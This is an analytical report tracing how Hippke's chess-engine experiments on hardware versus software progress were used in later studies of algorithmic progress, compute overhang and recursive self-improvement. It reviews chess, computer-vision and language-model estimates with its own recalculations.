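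A reviewer of the post on Rebel and Stockfish had referred back to it several times when trying to estimate takeoff speeds and the pace of algorithmic progress apart from hardware. The reviewer wanted a further experiment in chess and Go to see how large a material disadvantage a player could overcome with more intelligence or compute.

### What later posts took from Hippke

Alexander's essay includes Hippke's results only by quoting Christiano's comment, and the quotation omits the closing note on Deep Blue. Alexander wrote that the two biggest influences on him were Christiano's table comparing natural and human designs and Shulman's view that new methods appear once enough compute is available. Shulman had cited the chess experiments, so they indirectly support that conclusion. In February 2026 Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra's date no longer seemed plausible,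 though most of her disputed assumptions had held up.

*The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, posted in October 2020, uses one sentence from Hippke as one of several examples: the finding that modern algorithms could have reached Deep Blue's level on a 1994 desktop computer. Its forecast that algorithms would become 100 to 1,000 times more efficient by 2030 is based instead on OpenAI's study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. The range happens to match Hippke's. The author later added a note expressing less confidence in algorithmic progress. A commenter had objected that a problem is much easier to solve efficiently once someone has already solved it, so such gains are weak evidence about unsolved problems. The same objection applies to SF8, whose developers knew that a computer could beat Kasparov.

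In *Efficiency and resource use scaling parity* (2023), Ege Erdil used the numbers to compare the gains from software and hardware. He put SF8 at about 3,000 Elo on home computers of 1997, against 2,500 for the programs of the time, and at 3,400 on the hardware of 2015. Software thus adds 500 points and hardware 400, or 56% and 44% of the total, which Erdil called roughly half each. He described this as progress since Deep Blue, but the starting figure of 2,500 is for programs on home computers, and Deep Blue was far stronger.

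The split between software and hardware also depends on which is changed first. Erdil's figures come from changing the software first and then the hardware. Reversing the order would require knowing how well the 1997 program plays on the 2015 machine, which is the kind of measurement that failed with Rebel. If that program reached 2,800, hardware would account for 300 of the 900 points instead of 400.

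Erdil thought he saw the same even split in computer vision and in economic growth, and offered a model to explain it. In the model, performance is the product of several factors, such as resources and efficiency, and each grows with investment at diminishing returns. If people divide their spending optimally and everything grows exponentially, each factor's growth rate equals its returns to investment multiplied by the growth rate of total investment. An even split would then mean that resources and efficiency offer similar returns. But Erdil warned that the model works poorly for niche problems, where hardware improves because of spending elsewhere. Chess is such a problem, since chess programmers did not pay to develop faster processors. The model therefore doesn't explain his chess figures, though they can illustrate the pattern.

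By his numbers, SF8 has a 500-point lead on equal hardware, which is worth about 95% of the points in a match (own calculation). Christiano's time traveller would therefore have easily beaten competitors with the same hardware. Christiano's factor of 50 applies only if the time traveller uses the better software to match the 1995 champion with less compute.

### Idle hardware and training hardware

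devrandom's post of 2024 on an extreme compute overhang takes no number from Hippke. It lists his post as a reference on "a slightly different dynamic", since Hippke's overhang is idle hardware awaiting better algorithms and devrandom's is the hardware a developer has just used to train an AI. The estimate of a million or more copies starts from an Nvidia H100 chip that produces 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. If one copy needs 40 per second, each chip serves 50 copies, and the 24,000 chips on which Meta trained its Llama 3 model could serve 1.2 million.

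devrandom's overhang would exist even if nobody could improve the algorithms any further, and better algorithms might even reduce it. If they mainly make training cheaper, the developer needs a smaller cluster and has fewer chips available when training ends, a possibility devrandom mentions.

*Taboo “compute overhang”* recommends avoiding the term or defining it each time. Under its preferred definition, which is different again, an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

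The main technical objection to devrandom is that, although all copies can share the trained model, each needs its own working memory for the text it is processing. A commenter calculated that, for a model with about 100 trillion parameters, a million copies would need around 10 million chips even if each copy's own memory were only 1% of the model's size. At ten chips per copy, a cluster of 24,000 chips could run about 2,400 copies (own calculation), although developers would presumably train so large a model on a larger cluster. Another commenter replied that, in practice, generating text is only about 3 to 10 times less efficient than reading it. The first commenter answered that this ratio reflects the short inputs most customers send, and that copies working on long tasks would need much more memory.

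## Use in studies of algorithmic progress, 2022 to 2026

Neil Thompson of MIT and two colleagues cite two of Hippke's posts in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, their 2022 study of what faster computers have done for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They cite one post for the finding about the 1994 desktop computer, and the other, the July 2021 post on chess scaling, for the statement that old programs would play much better on modern hardware. The statement is almost certainly true, but in that post Hippke slowed down a modern engine rather than speeding up an old one. He tried the reverse only once, in the match where Rebel 6 lost every game. Neither citation affects the study's numbers.

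### A regression on 31 chess programs

The study's chess estimate comes from a regression of Elo on the logarithm of compute, using 31 data points. Each tenfold increase in compute is associated with 242 more Elo points, and compute explains 88% of the variation in ratings. Thompson and his colleagues attribute the remaining 12% to other factors, including algorithmic improvement that doesn't depend on compute.

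Computers and software both improved throughout the period, so a regression on compute alone can't separate their effects. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute by itself adds 121 Elo points, and better software adds 17 points a year on any machine. Compute in the chess data grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or tenfold in about seven years, and software would add another 121 points in that time. The regression would give 242 points per tenfold increase in compute and could fit almost perfectly, although half the gain came from software (own calculation). A cross-era comparison avoids this problem by running software from different years on the same hardware.

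Something like this probably happened. At 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, growth in compute accounts for 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained in an average year, which leaves fewer than four for everything else. Yet Stockfish gained about 150 points at constant compute between versions 8 and 11, released a little over three years apart, or nearly 50 a year (own calculation). Although this period is short and recent, the difference is large.

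The 88% is the share of variation in chess performance that compute explains, not the share of progress it caused. In Go, the study finds almost the same slope, 246 points per tenfold increase in compute, but compute explains only 49% of the variation because Go programs scatter more widely around the line. The measure of compute also partly reflects software, because the study counts chess positions per second, and faster code raises that number on the same machine.

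Thompson and his colleagues defend their causal reading by citing experiments. A weather agency, for example, can run a forecast for twice as long and check whether it improves. Such tests show that more compute helps, but not how much of the historical gain it produced. In their conclusion, they are more careful and credit computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". The 88% therefore combines two of Christiano's three factors, bigger computers and software adapted to them, and probably includes some of the third.

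### How the threshold changes the answer

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, cite Christiano's question but not Hippke. They study ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs used to test image recognition. They adopt Christiano's distinction between improvements that help at any scale and improvements that suit larger machines. They give a better sorting method as an example of the first kind. For the second, they cite an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy shrank a modern image network until it used no more compute than a network from 1989, and found that it performed poorly.

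They also examined the method behind OpenAI's 16-month halving time for image recognition. The result depends on the accuracy level chosen. They estimated that the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halves every 7.7 months, compared with every 5.4 months for 84% and every 0.67 months for 88%.

Nearly all of that range comes from the last step. A halving every 0.67 months would cut the compute requirement about 250,000-fold in a year (own calculation), which can't describe steady progress. The figure arises because older methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach 88%. Christiano's comparison of hardware and software in chess similarly depended on the chosen playing level.

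Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one model to the compute, data, date and accuracy of many published systems, so they did not have to choose a threshold. They divided the gains using Shapley values, which average what each factor adds across every possible order of substitution. Unlike Erdil's later chess figures, the results therefore do not depend on the order. Algorithms account for 25% to 71% of the improvement, depending on the two systems compared.

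"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" (2022) gives a central estimate that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. This estimate counts gains from adapting to larger machines as algorithmic progress, along with improvements that help at any scale. The paper's model assumes that a year of progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor for small and large systems, and Erdil and Besiroglu deliberately used each system at the size its developers chose.

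For chess, Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2022 study by Tom Adamczewski, *The relative importance of hardware and software progress*. They report that Adamczewski compared engines at a fixed clock speed and found hardware about twice as important as software. Christiano's figures for the 1995 level give a similar ratio. Hippke's test of SF3 and SF13 suggests that software mattered more, but it covers only 2013 to 2021, when desktop processors improved slowly. Fixing the clock speed doesn't fully hold compute constant, because newer processors do more work in each cycle. If Adamczewski's engines ran on processors of different ages, some hardware progress would have counted as software.

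### Returns to research in Stockfish's records

*Estimating Idea Production*, by Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho, uses Stockfish's records to study how much extra effort speeds up software progress, the question behind Christiano's interest in chess. It cites neither Christiano nor Hippke.

The calculation needs measures of software efficiency and effort. For efficiency, the three used the Elo gains that Stockfish's developers publish for successive versions. On the advice of a major contributor to the project, they converted a gain of ΔE points into an efficiency factor of exp(ΔE/143). A gain of about 99 points (143 × ln 2) gives a factor of 2, which counts as halving the compute needed. For effort, they used the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the shared platform on which developers try out changes.

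They then fitted a standard equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is efficiency, I is effort and θ is a constant. The larger β is, the faster improvements become harder to find as the engine gets better. The larger λ is, the more extra effort speeds up progress. The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research. When efficiency and effort both grow exponentially, efficiency grows r times as fast as effort.

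The value r = 1 is a threshold in arguments about AI that does AI research. If better software supplies the research effort, so that I rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), and progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1.

For Stockfish, they found λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476, which gives r = 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is below 1, but too uncertain to rule out a value above 1. A cruder method, which divides the yearly growth of efficiency (55%) by that of testing (23%), gives 2.4. This method works well when both series grow exponentially, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network.

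The result depends heavily on the figure of 99 Elo points per doubling. In this equation, r is proportional to the number of doublings that a given Elo gain represents, so it would exceed 1 if a doubling were worth less than 82 points (own calculation). Hippke's results provide two checks, and they point in opposite directions:

| Basis for the conversion | Elo points per doubling | Resulting r |
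|---|---|---|
| Formula used in the study | 99 | 0.83 |
| SF3 against SF13: 631 points, 32 times the compute | 126 | 0.65 |
| SF8 at modern speeds | about 30 | about 2.7 |

The last two rows are this report's own calculations. The third row is the weaker check, because SF8's curve and the developers' published gains don't share an Elo scale. Still, the value of a doubling clearly changes with the machine's speed, and a single constant can't represent that. *Estimating Idea Production* acknowledges the general problem that a software innovation may save more compute in large applications than in small ones.

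Using Fishtest runs to measure effort also has weaknesses. The runs measure computation rather than labor, so the estimate doesn't isolate what more programmers would achieve. Developers may also test more when the engine seems ready to improve, so progress could drive effort as well as result from it.

### Scale-dependent progress in language models

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in language models. Thompson is a co-author, but this time the references include neither Hippke nor Christiano's question. The paper starts from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tries to identify which innovations were responsible.

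They first took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most of these replacements less than doubled the compute needed. Together, all the innovations they tested, including the switch to Transformers from an older type of network called the LSTM, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate measurements would have given 21.7, so the gains partly overlap.

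They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times the Transformer's compute to reach an easy target and 29 times to reach a harder one. Extending the trend gives a factor of about 77 at 2017 training budgets and 352 at 2023 budgets. The other modern components showed almost no such dependence on scale.

The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a training budget between a larger network and more text. A recipe published in 2020 put too much of each budget increase into network size. A 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla after the model that demonstrated it, contributed a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets. Everything besides the two scale-dependent changes contributed a factor of about 2.6, bringing the total gain to a factor of 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues compare the logarithms of the factors because the factors multiply, and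 by that measure the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain.

For a small budget of 10^16 operations, they estimated a total gain since 2012 of only about 20-fold. This figure corresponds to the old-hardware ratio in Christiano's two chess matches, and 3,360 corresponds to the new-hardware ratio. Better software would account for a factor of 20, and adaptation to larger machines for the remaining factor of 168 (own calculation). Hippke saw the same pattern on a smaller scale when SF8's lead over older engines narrowed on the slowest computers.

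Because of scale dependence, the rate of progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two, so by that comparison there is no progress.

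The 88% is less certain than the finding that gains increase with scale. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the figures for 2023 come from extending the fitted lines over several more orders of magnitude of compute. Better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap with Transformers. The Chinchilla figure also assumes that developers followed the earlier recipe. When the researchers made the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller, the scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. They think better data or many small innovations might explain the difference.

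### If compute stops growing

The advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grew from a factor of about 77 in 2017 to 352 in 2023. This increase required larger models but no new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, may slow algorithmic progress substantially. They add that such limits would make new methods harder to find, because a method that helps only at large scale may show little benefit in a small test.

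In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the rate of algorithmic progress without accounting for scale dependence. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and modeled it as k × log(compute) + b, where b represents the quality of the algorithms. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and the average k was 0.168. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The uncertainty range runs from no reduction to a factor of 50.

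Ho and colleagues infer that capabilities would keep rising by about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stayed fixed, a little over half the recent pace of 0.55. This assumes that k stays the same. If newer algorithms gain more from each increase in compute, a calculation with a fixed k counts the extra gain as a rise in b, and that part of the 0.3 would disappear once compute stopped growing. They acknowledge that progress may be faster at large scale and say they lack the data to test it. Their own values of k for three generations of Meta's Llama models show no upward trend, at 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, but each value is based on only four models, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the last value.

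*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) examines whether AI that improves AI could keep accelerating without further growth in compute or human labor. It cites Gundlach's team and the Stockfish estimates, but neither Hippke nor Christiano's chess question. An appendix compares two simple models. In the usual one, capability is C = A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, so better algorithms always help. In the other, C = min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only until A reaches T.

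With T fixed at 100, for example, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000 in both models. Raising A further to 1,000 increases capability to 100,000 in the first model but leaves it at 10,000 in the second (own calculation). If the second model were right, automated research would soon stop producing gains unless compute kept growing.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the second model an extreme case and offer another explanation for the pattern in the data. Developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that their machines couldn't use efficiently. On this view, research would change direction if compute stopped growing, and past progress would understate what is possible on a fixed budget. Hippke similarly thought that nobody tuned chess engines for very slow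 machines.

Their main calculation still relies on the usual model, although they write that Gundlach's team showed "conclusively" that it is wrong. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if one extra point on a standard capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9%. The same paper also lists a slower rate of 1.5-fold a year for small-scale training. With that rate and the other inputs unchanged, the required effect would rise from 0.15 to about 0.42 in logarithmic terms, or roughly 50% per point (own calculation).

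Estimates of the overall rate of algorithmic progress still differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of threefold a year for the initial training of language models, and of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole development process. They note that estimates of training compute are uncertain for models released since 2024, and call for efficiency measurements at several scales. Hippke could make such measurements in chess by limiting how many positions a finished engine searched. Researchers have to retrain each version of a language model at every scale, and only a few companies can afford to do this at the largest scales.
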